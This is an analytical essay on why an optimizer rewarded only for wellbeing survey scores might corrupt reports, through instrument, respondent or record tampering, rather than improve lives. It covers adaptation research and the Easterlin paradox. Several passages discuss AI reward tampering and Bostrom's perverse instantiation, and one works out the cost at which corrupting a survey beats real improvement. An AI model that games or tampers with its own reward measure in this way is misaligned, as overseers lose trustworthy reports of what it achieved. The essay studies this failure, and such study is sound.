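# Why an optimizer may find it cheaper to corrupt wellbeing reports than to improve lives

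## How a life becomes a wellbeing score, and where the cost argument enters

Subjective wellbeing is how people think and feel about their own lives. Researchers measure it by asking them, usually with one question answered on a scale from 0 to 10. Close to 90% of the member states of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collect life satisfaction data in nationally representative household surveys (OECD, 2025). The British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, the Green Book, values one extra point of life satisfaction for one person for one year at £15,920 in 2024 prices, according to the Centre for Economic Performance at the London School of Economics.

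Once money or votes depend on a wellbeing score, somebody has a reason to raise it. They can improve people's lives, or they can change the reports without changing the lives. The cost-asymmetry argument holds that changing the reports usually takes fewer resources, so a ministry, company or AI system rewarded only for the score will put most of its effort there. Such an agent is called an optimizer, meaning a human or machine that chooses its actions by how much they raise a given score.

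### From circumstances to reward

A woman loses her job and feels the loss in money worries and empty mornings. Some months later, an interviewer phones and asks her to rate her life. She has to combine all of this, along with her health and her marriage, into one judgement, and then turn that judgement into a whole number. The interviewer records the number, a statistician averages it with about a thousand others, and the average reaches whoever rewards the optimizer.

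Her circumstances affect her answer, but only loosely. *Giving to others* (Plant, McGuire and colleagues, 2025), a chapter on the cost-effectiveness of charities, estimates that unemployment in high-income countries lowers life satisfaction by about half a point, depression lowers it by 1.3 points, and a doubling of income raises it by 0.2. But she can answer only in whole numbers. If she was at 7 before, she will say 7 again or 6, and the half-point drop appears only in the average over many people like her.

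The wording she hears depends on the survey. In the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), the standard life satisfaction question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", with zero meaning "not at all satisfied" and 10 "completely satisfied". The British version, in HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), ends "with your life nowadays". According to the OECD's notes for interviewers, "these days" should draw out a considered judgement rather than the mood of the moment.

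The other common instrument is the Cantril ladder, which the social researcher Hadley Cantril published in 1965 and which the World Happiness Report uses to rank countries. The respondent pictures a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where the top is "the best possible life for you" and the bottom is the worst. The interviewer then asks which step "you personally feel you stand on" now. The question is easy to translate because it doesn't use the words "happiness" or "satisfaction". It also lets respondents decide what both ends of the scale mean, which Gallup, the polling company that fields the question worldwide, counts as a strength. But someone can climb a step because her idea of the best possible life has shrunk, even if nothing else in her life has improved.

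Anyone who treats the answer to a wellbeing question as a measure of how well a life is going makes a large assumption. According to the Bennett School (2022), a public policy school at Cambridge, the answer has to reflect everything that makes up a person's quality of life, and nothing irrelevant. Survey designers know that irrelevant things affect answers. The OECD tells them to ask the question early, ideally straight after the demographic items, and never just after questions on health or household finances, which could influence the reply.

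Averaging also involves choices. The OECD recommends reporting the mean, leaving out missing values, together with a measure of spread and the share of people who answer 4 or less. Leaving out missing values makes the mean higher when a miserable person refuses to answer than when they answer. Each summary also rewards different changes. The mean rises as much when someone moves from 8 to 9 as when someone moves from 3 to 4. The share at 4 or below improves only when someone moves from 4 or below to 5 or above. Gallup also reports the share of people who are "thriving", those who put themselves on step 7 or higher today and expect to stand on step 8 or higher in five years. An optimizer rewarded for that share gains nothing by lifting a person from 2 to 5.

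Two units keep the real gain apart from the recorded one. A WELLBY, or wellbeing-year, is one extra point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year. Happier Lives Institute's *The WELLBY* gives the calculation as a plain product:

WELLBYs = points gained × years the gain lasts × people who gain

A person who rises from 6 to 7 and stays there for two years has gained 2 WELLBYs. What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* explains that every point counts equally in this unit, wherever it falls on the scale, and so does every person.

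A reported point-year is one extra recorded point for one person for one year, whether or not that person's life changed. The optimizer is rewarded for reported point-years. If the average score in a country of 50 million adults rises from 7.0 to 7.1 and stays there for a year, the gain is 5 million reported point-years, but the number of WELLBYs gained could be 5 million or zero.

### The argument and its origins

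In *Happiness and Public Choice*, the economists Frey and Stutzer (2010) warned that politicians and officials would have an incentive to manipulate a happiness index as soon as it mattered politically. They connected this to Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical relationship tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's phrasing is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

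Supply Side Liberal's *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law* (2019), a blog post by an economist who works on such indexes, describes how Goodhart's law could affect even an honest government. In experiments with hypothetical choices, people were more likely to choose the option with the higher income than to predict that it would make them happier or more satisfied. This suggests that the survey question gives too little weight to what money buys. It may also give too little weight to the future or to the welfare of foreigners. A government that sincerely tried to maximize life satisfaction on a fixed budget would then spend too little on education, foreign aid or basic income support. The score would rise while people got less of what they want, even though nobody had tampered with the answers. Goodhart's law is therefore broader than the cost argument, which concerns scores that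 rise without the satisfaction they are supposed to record.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where an AI system fulfils a goal to the letter but in a way that the people who set it would reject. A very capable system told to make us smile might paralyse our facial muscles into permanent grins, and one told to make us happy might plant electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. The system may understand that nobody meant this, but its goal is to make us smile, not to do what we intended. In Bostrom's example, it chooses paralysis over jokes because paralysis meets the goal more completely. In the cost argument, a system would choose to corrupt wellbeing reports because doing so takes fewer resources than improving lives.

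Written out, it goes like this:

1. The optimizer's reward depends only on the record.
2. Lasting real gains in life satisfaction cost much per reported point-year.
3. Altered reports cost little per reported point-year.
4. The optimizer is indifferent to how the score rises.
5. So the optimizer spends mostly on altering reports.

Premises 2 and 3, the two about cost, are empirical. Researchers can measure how a programme of therapy or cash transfers affects life satisfaction, and at what price. The price of a false report is also an empirical question, but it is harder to observe because people who falsify reports don't disclose what they spend. Premises 1 and 4 are about what the optimizer's designers chose to reward and what other goals, if any, it has.

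Either of the two design premises can hold without the other. A minister whose career depends on the wellbeing score fits premise 1, but she does not fit premise 4 if she would be ashamed to doctor a survey. Premise 1 fails, even for a minister without shame, if an auditor checks the score against suicide rates and hospital admissions and reduces the reward when they disagree.

Present-day governments mostly do not satisfy premise 1, which is a reason not to read the argument as a description of them. HM Treasury tells officials to use wellbeing evidence alongside their existing methods. *Using Subjective Well-Being as a Headline Indicator in Dashboards* (Burger, Courchesne and colleagues, 2026) argues that wellbeing should have the most prominent place in national statistics but should not be the sole policy target. The paper also addresses Frey and Stutzer's further worry that citizens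 would shade their answers to sway policy, and replies that "we do not have evidence of this". That is a fair reply, but few citizens have yet had much reason to try, and surveys with little riding on them cannot show how people would answer if the results mattered much more.

The premises also don't fully support the conclusion, because the optimizer's next move depends on the effort needed to gain the next point, which can differ greatly from the average. If a few real improvements take very little effort, an indifferent optimizer will make those too, because they are an easy way to raise the score. "Mostly" in the conclusion therefore depends on how quickly the easy real improvements run out, and on how quickly corruption becomes harder or riskier as it grows.

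### Three points of attack, and the arithmetic of samples

A hotel manager whose bonus depends on guests' ratings can raise them in three ways without improving anyone's stay. He can send the questionnaire only to guests who stayed in the renovated wing. This is instrument corruption, which means raising the score by changing the question, its setting or the choice of who answers. He can have the receptionist plead for a 10 at checkout because her job depends on it. This is respondent corruption, which means raising the score by influencing the people who answer without improving their lives. Or he can throw away the worst cards before anyone works out the average. This is record corruption, which means inventing, deleting or altering answers or the averages computed from them. Machine learning researchers study the same kinds of interference as reward tampering, in which an agent interferes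 with the process that computes its reward instead of doing the task.

Even before looking at prices, we can expect corrupting wellbeing reports to cost less than improving lives, because a survey samples very few people, while a programme that improves lives has to reach the population. Gallup's *Worldwide Research Methodology and Codebook* gives 1,000 as the typical sample for each country in its World Poll.

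In the example country of 50 million adults, the optimizer must produce 5 million WELLBYs to raise the true average by a tenth of a point for a year. To raise the surveyed average by the same amount, it needs 100 extra points spread over 1,000 answers. Each respondent stands for 50,000 people, so raising one answer by one point adds 50,000 reported point-years. The cheapest charity on Plant and colleagues' list, a campaign against lead exposure in Ghana, produces a WELLBY for $9.23. Even if the optimizer could buy unlimited real gains at that price, 50,000 of them would cost about $460,000. Corrupting the survey is cheaper if the optimizer can shift one answer by one point for less than that.

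The break-even price of an altered answer is lower in a larger survey. With 100,000 respondents, each represents only 500 people, and the price falls to about $4,600. The World Happiness Report combines three years of answers, so a false one counts for about a third as much in any single ranking but affects three rankings.

The leverage comes from reaching the sample, and it doesn't depend on the reports being false. An optimizer that knew which thousand people Gallup was about to call could send each of them a large cheque, actually improve their lives, and get the same 50,000 to 1 leverage. Random selection protects the survey against this, as long as nobody learns the names in advance.

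The same protection makes it expensive to corrupt reports by influencing respondents. An optimizer that cannot find out who they will be has to influence the whole country, so it must pay to reach 50 million people, just as it would with a programme that helped them. Rewording the question or changing the file avoids this cost, because a new wording affects every answer at once and changing the file requires no contact with anyone.

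## Why gains in life satisfaction fade: adaptation and set points

A clerk who gets a pay rise is usually pleased for some months, then comes to see the new salary as normal. This is an example of hedonic adaptation, in which a gain or loss in wellbeing fades as people get used to their new circumstances. A gain that fades yields fewer WELLBYs than one that lasts. If gains fade quickly, an optimizer that improves lives has to keep spending resources on new improvements just to hold the score where it is.

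For decades many psychologists held a stronger view, that people always return to their original level of life satisfaction. If so, no amount of money would buy a lasting rise, and the premise that lasting gains are expensive would be trivially true. Later evidence contradicts this view but shows that people do adapt to many things.

### How people get used to a change

One explanation is habituation. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) traces it to the psychologist Harry Helson, who studied perception. Helson proposed that people judge each new stimulus against an "adaptation level", the level that feels neutral to them, and he modelled it as a weighted geometric mean of all the stimuli they have experienced before. For example, a ten-kilo box feels heavy to someone who has only ever lifted light ones, but not after she has worked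 in a warehouse for a month.

Suppose the clerk earned $2,000 a month for two years and now earns $3,000, and that every past month counts equally. On the first payday, the new salary is 50% above what feels neutral. After two years at $3,000, the neutral level has risen to about $2,450, so the salary is only 22% above it. A cut back to $2,000 would now feel like a loss, although she was once used to it.

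The psychologists Brickman and Campbell applied this model to happiness in 1971 and called the result a hedonic treadmill, because only a constant supply of new improvements could keep anyone above neutral. They added that people also compare themselves with those around them, so a gain that everyone receives may not please anyone for long. They concluded that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood", because bad memories keep the neutral level low.

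Rising aspirations are another explanation. A woman who moves from a rented room to a flat may start to want a house. She might still enjoy the flat as much as she did on the first day but rate her life lower, because she now holds it to a higher standard. In a survey, this is hard to tell apart from rescaling, where the same number comes to mean a different level of wellbeing.

Other psychologists explain adaptation by attention. They argue that gains fade when people stop thinking about them, while changes that keep drawing attention keep their effect. The owner of a new kitchen stops noticing it after a few weeks, but a noisy road keeps interrupting her. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) wrote in *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* that nobody had yet tested these theories rigorously. They also described a finding that the theories have trouble explaining, which is that people who have been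 unemployed seem to stay less satisfied even after they find work again, when they have less reason to think about unemployment.

According to set-point theory, events change a person's wellbeing only for a while, and then it returns to a level of their own that depends largely on genes and temperament. This differs from Helson's model, where the neutral level follows a person's circumstances and everybody ends up feeling neutral. Headey and Wearing, who followed a group of Australians for eight years, added that personality also affects which events happen to people. Extraverts, for example, have more good experiences. So an event should change someone's wellbeing only if it is unusual for them.

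If gains fade because people stop noticing them, an optimizer can look for improvements that people keep noticing. But if each person has a fixed, inherited level of satisfaction, the optimizer's choice of improvement makes no difference in the long run.

### Lottery winners, accident victims and twins

The best-known evidence for adaptation is a small study, *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), which compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 controls and with 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were not significantly happier than the controls, and they took less pleasure in a series of ordinary events. Brickman and his colleagues suggested that everyday pleasures look small next to winning a fortune, and that winners get used to the new pleasures that money brings.

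The accident victims were clearly less happy than the controls, although many people remember the study as showing that paralysed people are about as happy as everyone else. Using the published data, Diener and colleagues put the gap at about 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call large. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.) *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2003) points out that nobody had measured the victims' happiness before their accidents. If many of them had been young, active and happier than average, their happiness fell by more than this gap.

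The result for the winners is weak because there were only 22 of them. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, recalculated the effect as 0.014 standard deviations of happiness per $100,000 won, with a standard error of 0.025. The winners' average prize was $1.18 million. If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, the winners were about 0.17 standard deviations happier than the controls, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.4 below to 0.7 above. So the data are compatible with a gain from winning almost as large as the gap between the accident victims and the controls.

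Twin studies gave set-point theory its main support. In *Happiness Is a Stochastic Phenomenon*, Lykken and Tellegen (1996) gave several thousand middle-aged twins a wellbeing scale from a personality questionnaire. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half, so researchers can estimate the influence of genes from how much more alike the identical pairs are. Lykken and Tellegen attributed between 44% and 52% of the variation in wellbeing to genetic differences. They also retested smaller groups after 4.5 and 10 years to separate people's stable level of wellbeing from temporary ups and downs, and estimated that the stable level was close to 80% heritable. Income, education, marital status, social position and religious commitment each accounted for no more than about 3% of the variation in wellbeing.

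People may still be able to become happier, although some researchers concluded from such results that trying is futile. Heritability describes why people in a given population differ from one another. It doesn't tell us what would happen if their circumstances changed. Height is also highly heritable, but generations that ate better grew taller.

The 3% figure is also easy to misread. A condition that lowers wellbeing by 1.2 standard deviations but affects only one person in a hundred would account for about 1.4% of the variation in the whole population, because 99% of people don't have it. Curing it would still help the people who have it a great deal. An optimizer looking for real gains should therefore consider the size of the effect on the people affected, which the share of variation measures poorly.

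### Following the same people for years

To test whether people return to an earlier level of life satisfaction, researchers need to know what that level was. Panel surveys record it by interviewing the same people every year. The German Socio-Economic Panel has done this since 1984, asking people to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Its sample is large enough that thousands of people marry, lose jobs or fall ill between interviews, and researchers already have their earlier answers.

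Drawing on this panel and other work, Diener and colleagues proposed five revisions to the treadmill theory:

1. People's usual level is above neutral. In the World Values Survey, 80% of respondents described themselves as very or quite happy.
2. The usual level differs from person to person, partly because of temperament.
3. Wellbeing has several components, each with its own level. Life satisfaction can rise while pleasant emotions become less frequent.
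4. A person's usual level can change.
5. People differ in how far they adapt to the same event.

The claim that people's usual levels of life satisfaction change matters most for how hard it is to produce a real gain. Fujita and Diener followed Germans over 17 years and compared each person's average life satisfaction in the first five years with their average in the last five. Most people were fairly stable, but for 24% the difference was statistically significant, and for 9% it was about two standard deviations or more. The comparison doesn't show whether a policy could have caused such changes, since it includes changes from every cause.

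Studies of single events show more clearly what people adapt to. Lucas and colleagues used 15 years of data on more than 24,000 people to study changes in marital status. Marriage fits the old theory well. Satisfaction rose around the wedding and, on average, returned to its earlier level about two years later. Widows and widowers took about eight years to recover almost completely.

By contrast, Lucas found that people's satisfaction dropped when they became disabled and then recovered very little. The study used two national panels and followed people for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Those with an official certificate of 100% disability were 1.20 standard deviations below their earlier level. If the answers were spread about as widely as those in the Swedish survey discussed below, that is about 2.3 points on the 0 to 10 scale.

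The evidence on divorce and job loss is less settled. In 2006, Diener and colleagues reported lasting drops after both. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) examined 20 waves of the German panel in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* and could not reject complete adaptation to either. Diener and Lucas co-wrote both papers, so the conflicting findings do not come from opposing groups of researchers.

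| Event | Diener and colleagues, 2006 | Clark and colleagues, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Short rise, quick return | Complete adaptation not rejected |
| Death of a spouse | About eight years, not quite complete | Complete adaptation not rejected |
| Divorce | Lasting drop | Complete adaptation not rejected |
| Layoff | Lasting drop | Complete adaptation not rejected |
| Unemployment | Lasting drop, even after finding work | Little adaptation among men |
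| Severe disability | Drop of 1.20 standard deviations, little recovery | Not among the events studied |

If a study does not reject full adaptation, its data are compatible with a full return to the earlier level of satisfaction, but they may also be compatible with a modest lasting loss. Part of the disagreement could come from the choice of baseline year. Clark and colleagues found that satisfaction often begins to change before the event itself. A couple heading for divorce may already be miserable a year before they separate. A researcher who uses that year as the baseline will find that they recover completely, even if they remain less satisfied than they were in an earlier, happier year.

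The finding on unemployment holds up better. Unemployment can last for years after a layoff, and men who stayed out of work showed little sign of getting used to it. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed set point, or with the idea that people adapt to any condition that stays the same.

Individuals also differ widely from these averages. Diener and colleagues point out that changes in people's satisfaction after marriage varied almost as much as their satisfaction had varied beforehand. Those who reacted most happily were often still above their old level many years later, but others became lastingly less satisfied, which offset these gains in the average. People who were less satisfied before marrying tended to gain more, perhaps because happier people already had plenty of company and support.

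If an optimizer could predict these differences, it could spend on the people who would keep their gains and get more lasting satisfaction for the same money than the average effect suggests. But it would need good predictions. The researchers had expected the happiest people to react most strongly to marriage, and found the opposite.

A return to baseline also doesn't prove that an event had no lasting effect. Suppose life satisfaction drifts down for most people over a certain decade, while those who marry end it where they began. Marriage has then kept them more satisfied than they would otherwise have been. For this reason, Diener and colleagues want researchers to compare people who went through an event with people who didn't, and to follow both groups over time. Even then, people who choose to marry may differ from those who don't in ways that no survey records.

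### A gain that lasted

Lotteries avoid that problem because chance decides who gets the money. Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. In one lottery, they matched each large winner with non-winners of the same sex and age who had held the same number of tickets. In the others, they compared people who had won different sums under the same prize plan in the same year. Luck alone determined the size of the prize within each group. They published their method of analysis before they saw any answers, and the invitation letter did not mention lotteries.

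Life satisfaction was 0.037 standard deviations higher for every $100,000 won after tax. Answers on the 0 to 10 scale had a standard deviation of 1.93, so the difference was about 0.07 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.12. The gain showed no sign of fading. The estimate was higher among people who had won at least 11 years earlier (0.058 standard deviations) than in the full sample, although early and late winners may differ in other ways.

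These lottery winners mostly spent their money slowly, and researchers could still detect the extra wealth more than a decade later. Satisfaction with personal finances rose by 0.067 standard deviations per $100,000 won. When Lindqvist and colleagues held financial satisfaction constant, the effect of winning on overall life satisfaction shrank by 73%. The winners seem to have stayed more satisfied with their lives largely because they stayed more satisfied with their finances.

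The effects on happiness and mental health were positive but smaller than the effect on life satisfaction, and the researchers could not distinguish them from zero. The gap between happiness and life satisfaction is surprising, because the two questions were very similar and people who scored high on one usually scored high on the other. It supports the view that different components of wellbeing can respond differently to the same change. An optimizer rewarded for life satisfaction would have some reason to give people money, but much less if it were rewarded for happiness instead.

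The Swedish study rules out complete adaptation to wealth, but it cannot show how much adaptation took place in the first five years, because nobody in the sample had won that recently. The winners may have been much more satisfied in the first year and then lost most of that gain before the survey. Earlier lottery studies measured wellbeing sooner after the win, but their estimates were too imprecise to distinguish a large early boost from no boost at all.

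British data on other events do show a decline from a high starting point. Lindqvist and colleagues compared their result with estimates that Clark and Georgellis published in 2012 from a long-running British household panel. Within a year of unemployment, marriage, divorce, the death of a spouse or the birth of a child, the effect on life satisfaction was large compared with that of a $100,000 lottery prize. Between 5 and 17 years later, the effects were closer in size to the lottery effect, again with the exception of unemployment. The long-run British estimates are imprecise, so they show only roughly how much of each effect remains.

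A gain of 0.07 points in life satisfaction is small for $100,000. Even a gain that doesn't fade through adaptation can be expensive because it was small to begin with.

### What fading does to the price

We can separate the size of a gain from how long it lasts with a simple formula. Let *g* be the initial gain in points, *p* the share of it that lasts, and *k* the speed at which the rest fades. After *t* years the remaining gain is:

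G(t) = g[p + (1 − p)e^(−kt)]

At the start, *G* equals *g*. Many years later it has fallen to *gp*. If *p* is 0, the person returns to the old level, as in the strict set-point theory, and if *p* is 1, nothing fades. The speed *k* is 0.693 divided by the half-life, the time it takes for half of the temporary part to disappear, so a half-life of two years gives a *k* of about 0.35.

To get the number of point-years, we add up the remaining gain over a period of *T* years:

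Total = g[pT + (1 − p)(1 − e^(−kT))/k]

For a gain that starts at one point and has a two-year half-life, the totals are:

| Period counted | Nothing lasts (p = 0) | 30% lasts (p = 0.3) | Everything lasts (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 years | 2.2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 30 years | 2.9 | 11.0 | 30 |

If a programme costs $3,000 for each person whose life satisfaction it raises by one point, a gain that never fades costs $100 per point-year over 30 years. If 30% of the gain lasts and the rest fades with a half-life of two years, the cost is about $270 per point-year. If the whole gain fades at that rate, the cost is about $1,040, roughly ten times that of a permanent gain. With a half-life of eight years, complete adaptation multiplies the cost by less than three.

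The effect of adaptation on the optimizer's choice depends even more on how far ahead the optimizer looks. Over a four-year term, a gain that fades completely still produces more than half as many point-years as a permanent one. A minister who wants a better score before the next election therefore loses little by choosing improvements that people will soon take for granted. Adaptation makes real gains look like a poor way to raise the score mainly to an optimizer that cares about the score decades from now, and such an optimizer would also have to keep corrupting the reports for just as long.

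The lasting share of a gain is hard to measure, so it is easy to underestimate the price of a programme. In the early studies that Diener and colleagues describe, the effects of exercises meant to make people happier lasted at least six months in one case and a year or more in another. A six-month result is weak evidence that a gain is permanent, because a completely temporary gain with a two-year half-life would still be at 84% of its initial size. If a programme initially raises satisfaction by half a point, the temporary and permanent gains would differ by only 0.08 points at six months, which an ordinary trial is far too small to detect. Someone who assumes that the six-month result will hold for 30 years could underestimate the price by a factor of ten.

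However, adaptation doesn't reduce the benefit of every intervention. If people don't get used to a bad condition, preventing it brings a benefit for as long as the condition would have lasted. For example, a road-safety measure that spares one person 30 years of severe disability, with its loss of 2.3 points, is worth almost 70 point-years. A pleasant surprise that lifts someone by the same 2.3 points and then fades completely, with a two-year half-life, is worth fewer than 7.

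If unemployment lowers life satisfaction even after people return to work, the same reasoning favours keeping them in work over finding them new jobs later. An honest optimizer would do well to look first at the harms people adapt to least. Whether it can prevent those harms cheaply depends on what actual programmes cost.

Lasting gains in life satisfaction are possible. Swedish lottery winners were still more satisfied with their lives more than a decade after their win, and a quarter of the Germans in the 17-year comparison moved away from their earlier level. But many gains take more resources per point-year than their first effect suggests, sometimes several times more. This gives some support to the premise that real gains take a lot of resources, but only for changes to which people adapt, and only when the optimizer counts the years after the gain has faded.

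## Why national income growth moves average reports so little

The Swedish lottery winners became richer while most people around them did not, whereas economic growth makes nearly everyone richer. Growth seems to raise life satisfaction much less than the gap in satisfaction between rich and poor people would suggest. Yet it is one of the largest real improvements that governments try to produce. If decades of growth barely raise the average life satisfaction score, a government rewarded for that score has little reason to pursue growth.

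The economist Richard Easterlin described the problem in 1974, and Moses Abramovitz named it the Easterlin paradox in 1979, according to O'Connor's biographical memoir *Richard A. Easterlin* (2026). In its modern form, the paradox holds that richer people and countries report more happiness at any one time, but happiness does not rise faster where income grows faster over the long run. Researchers in this debate use "happiness" for people's ratings of their lives as a whole, including answers to both the life satisfaction question and the Cantril ladder.

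Most countries with long survey records have become happier. This is consistent with the paradox, because their growth rates do little to predict which of them gained the most.

### Comparing long-run trends

Easterlin and O'Connor (2022) describe the test in *The Easterlin Paradox*, a handbook chapter:

1. For each country, they fit a straight line through the average happiness ratings over the years. Its slope is the number of points gained or lost per year.
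2. They calculate the country's average annual growth in real GDP per head, which is output per person after inflation, over the same years.
3. They check whether countries with faster growth have steeper happiness slopes.

The last step fits the equation:

happiness trend = a + b × growth rate

Here *b* is the change in the average report, in points per year, associated with one extra percentage point of annual national income growth. If the paradox holds, *b* is close to zero.

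The test needs long records because happiness and income move together in the short run. In the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009, American happiness fell to the lowest level then on record, and it recovered along with the economy. Data that start at the bottom of a recession and end at the next peak will show both rising, even if both fall again in the next recession. Easterlin therefore recommended at least ten years of data, and preferably a full business cycle.

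Eastern Europe complicates the test. Incomes there collapsed after communism ended, and many people lost guaranteed jobs, health care and childcare at the same time. In 13 of these countries, the happiness surveys began too late to capture the fall, so they show only the recovery. Easterlin and O'Connor have a sound reason to leave these countries out of their preferred estimates, but doing so has a large effect on the result.

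Easterlin and O'Connor used two data sets covering up to 123 countries. One combines the World Values Survey with the European Values Study and goes back to 1981, and the other is the Gallup World Poll, which began in 2005. Their preferred estimates of *b* were 0.001 and 0.0024, and neither differed significantly from zero. O'Connor (2026), in a review also titled *The Easterlin Paradox*, notes that even at the largest of their estimates, a country would have to grow one percentage point faster every year for about 100 years to add one point to average happiness. The preferred estimates imply about 1,000 years and 420 years, respectively.

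In the example country of 50 million adults, the optimizer wanted to raise the average by a tenth of a point. With the largest estimate, that would take ten years of extra growth. With the Gallup estimate of 0.0024, a minister who added a percentage point to annual growth throughout a four-year term would raise the average by about 0.01, or roughly 10 points in total across 1,000 answers. That gain would be too small to detect in a survey of that size, because its average has a standard error of about 0.06.

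O'Connor argues that long-run trends show little benefit from growth to average happiness in poor countries as well as rich ones, although many people expect poor countries to benefit and comparisons between countries at a single point in time support that expectation. Nigeria's GDP per head more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, while its average life satisfaction fell. Life satisfaction in India stagnated despite similarly impressive growth. Across 71 less-developed countries, the relation between growth and happiness was smaller than in developed countries, and neither relation was statistically significant.

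### Neighbours, standards and side effects

Easterlin's main explanation was social comparison. An employee may enjoy a raise less if all her colleagues get one too, because it puts her no further ahead of them. Comparison can explain both halves of the paradox. In any given year, richer people are happier because they compare themselves with people who have less. As incomes rise, the people they compare themselves with get richer too, and the advantage disappears. People also adapt to their own higher incomes, which raises the standard by which they judge their lives.

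*Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?*, a re-analysis by the donor adviser Founders Pledge, raises a good objection to the idea that people compare themselves mainly with their neighbours. If they did, people in poor countries should not be much less happy than people in rich ones, yet they are.

Easterlin argued that people in rich countries are happier because of their social policies rather than their higher incomes. The countries of northwestern Europe that industrialised first also had strong institutions and more education, and they were the first to adopt worker protections, employment policies and social safety nets. His explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the same few countries changed in so many ways at once.

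Growth can also have side effects that cancel its benefits, such as pollution, congestion, inequality and declining trust. O'Connor writes that in China, rising unemployment and cuts to the welfare state appear to have offset a potential gain in happiness. Some economists think the harm itself can increase growth. For example, a family that no longer trusts its neighbours may pay for an alarm and a babysitter. Both purchases add to GDP, but the family is no better off than when the neighbours kept an eye on the house and the children.

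An optimizer could try to prevent the side effects of growth. Mikucka and colleagues found in 2017 that growth was more likely to accompany rising happiness where inequality was stable or falling and social trust held up. But an optimizer cannot make everyone richer than everyone else. If comparison is the main cause, a cheque will raise a person's rating most when her neighbours don't get one, so paying only the thousand people in a survey would raise their ratings more per cheque than paying the whole country.

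### What the critics dispute

The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued in 2008 that there is no Easterlin paradox and that growth does make people happier. Easterlin, in *Paradox Lost?*, replied that his critics mix long-run trends with growth rates from booms and recessions, which makes a flat relationship between growth and happiness look positive. Plant (2022), in *Will faster economic growth make us happier?*, reviewed the dispute and judged Easterlin's case to be stronger.

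The sociologist Ruut Veenhoven argued with Easterlin for three decades. In *Economic Growth and Happiness in Nations Between 1946-2019*, Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven examined 118 series of happiness ratings from 48 countries, each covering at least 20 years. The economy grew in every case, and happiness rose in 67 series and fell in 25. O'Connor replies that this count proves little, because two things can rise in the same country without one causing the other.

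Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven's comparison across countries is more relevant. Happiness tended to rise faster where the economy grew faster, but the correlation was weak, at 0.28, so growth accounts for about 8% of the variation in happiness trends. The result may also be less certain than it looks, because several series can come from the same country. When they used only series with identically worded questions, the correlation fell to 0.17.

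Founders Pledge accepted Easterlin and O'Connor's method but questioned how they read the results. An extra percentage point of annual growth takes about 71 years to make a country twice as rich as it would otherwise have been. Over that time, the preferred estimates of *b* imply total gains of 0.07 and 0.17 points. Founders Pledge put the gain from doubling a poor person's income through cash transfers at about 0.14 points, averaged over the household. Growth therefore seems to do about as much for a country as cash does for an individual. Comparisons between rich and poor countries suggest about 0.5 points per doubling.

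The estimates were also very sensitive to small changes in method. When Founders Pledge treated India, like China, as a country in transition from socialism and left it out, the gain per doubling rose from 0.17 to 0.3 points. Replacing the 2019 ratings with those from 2020 had about the same effect.

The table converts each estimate into the time needed to add one point to average happiness.

| Source of the estimate | Points per year from one extra percentage point of growth | Years to gain one point |
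|---|---|---|
| Easterlin and O'Connor, World and European Values surveys | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Easterlin and O'Connor, Gallup | 0.0024 | about 420 |
| Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven | 0.0035 | about 290 |
| Founders Pledge, without India or with 2020 ratings | about 0.004 | about 240 |
| Easterlin and O'Connor, largest estimate | about 0.01 | about 100 |

The two sides agree more about the numbers than about how to describe them. Veenhoven's estimate differs less from Easterlin's Gallup estimate than Easterlin's two preferred estimates differ from each other, and the paradox's defenders report the largest number in the table.

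All of these estimates are also very uncertain. In a comment under the Founders Pledge analysis, Plant relayed the economist Caspar Kaiser's point that the estimate of 0.001 is only a third of its standard error, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.005 to 0.007. At the bottom of that range, growth makes people less happy, while at the top it raises happiness by 0.5 points per doubling, which matches comparisons between countries. Plant concluded that researchers probably don't have enough data to know whether the paradox is true. That is a fair conclusion, but an optimizer needs only a rough idea of the size of the gain, and even the most favourable estimate is small.

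A small gain per person can add up to a lot when millions of people receive it. Founders Pledge estimated that raising annual growth in a country the size of Ethiopia from 2% to 3% for 40 years would be worth about 400 million person-years of doubled income. At 0.14 points per person-year, that is more than 50 million WELLBYs. Plant agreed with the principle but pointed out that nobody can produce the extra growth at will.

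O'Connor objected in the same discussion that 71 years is longer than people live in some countries, and that people need the extra income in every one of those years. He added up the extra income to get about 32 yearly doublings and divided the final gain in happiness by that number, which left almost nothing. The Founders Pledge researcher answered that the happiness gained in each year should be added up too. Over the first 13.5 years, the extra income adds up to one doubling for one year, and the extra happiness adds up to 0.2 point-years. O'Connor accepted this figure as a count of WELLBYs. His own figure of 0.027 points is how much higher the rating is at the end, whereas an optimizer rewarded for reported point-years would use the 0.2 figure.

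### What does raise national happiness

National happiness can change over the long run. O'Connor points to large differences between countries' long-run trends, which could not exist if every population returned to a fixed level. Easterlin thought that people compare themselves with others less, and adapt less, in family life and health than in money matters. He concluded that full employment and safety nets raise national happiness. In a study of ten European countries, he and O'Connor found that the generosity of the safety net best predicted long-run changes in life satisfaction.

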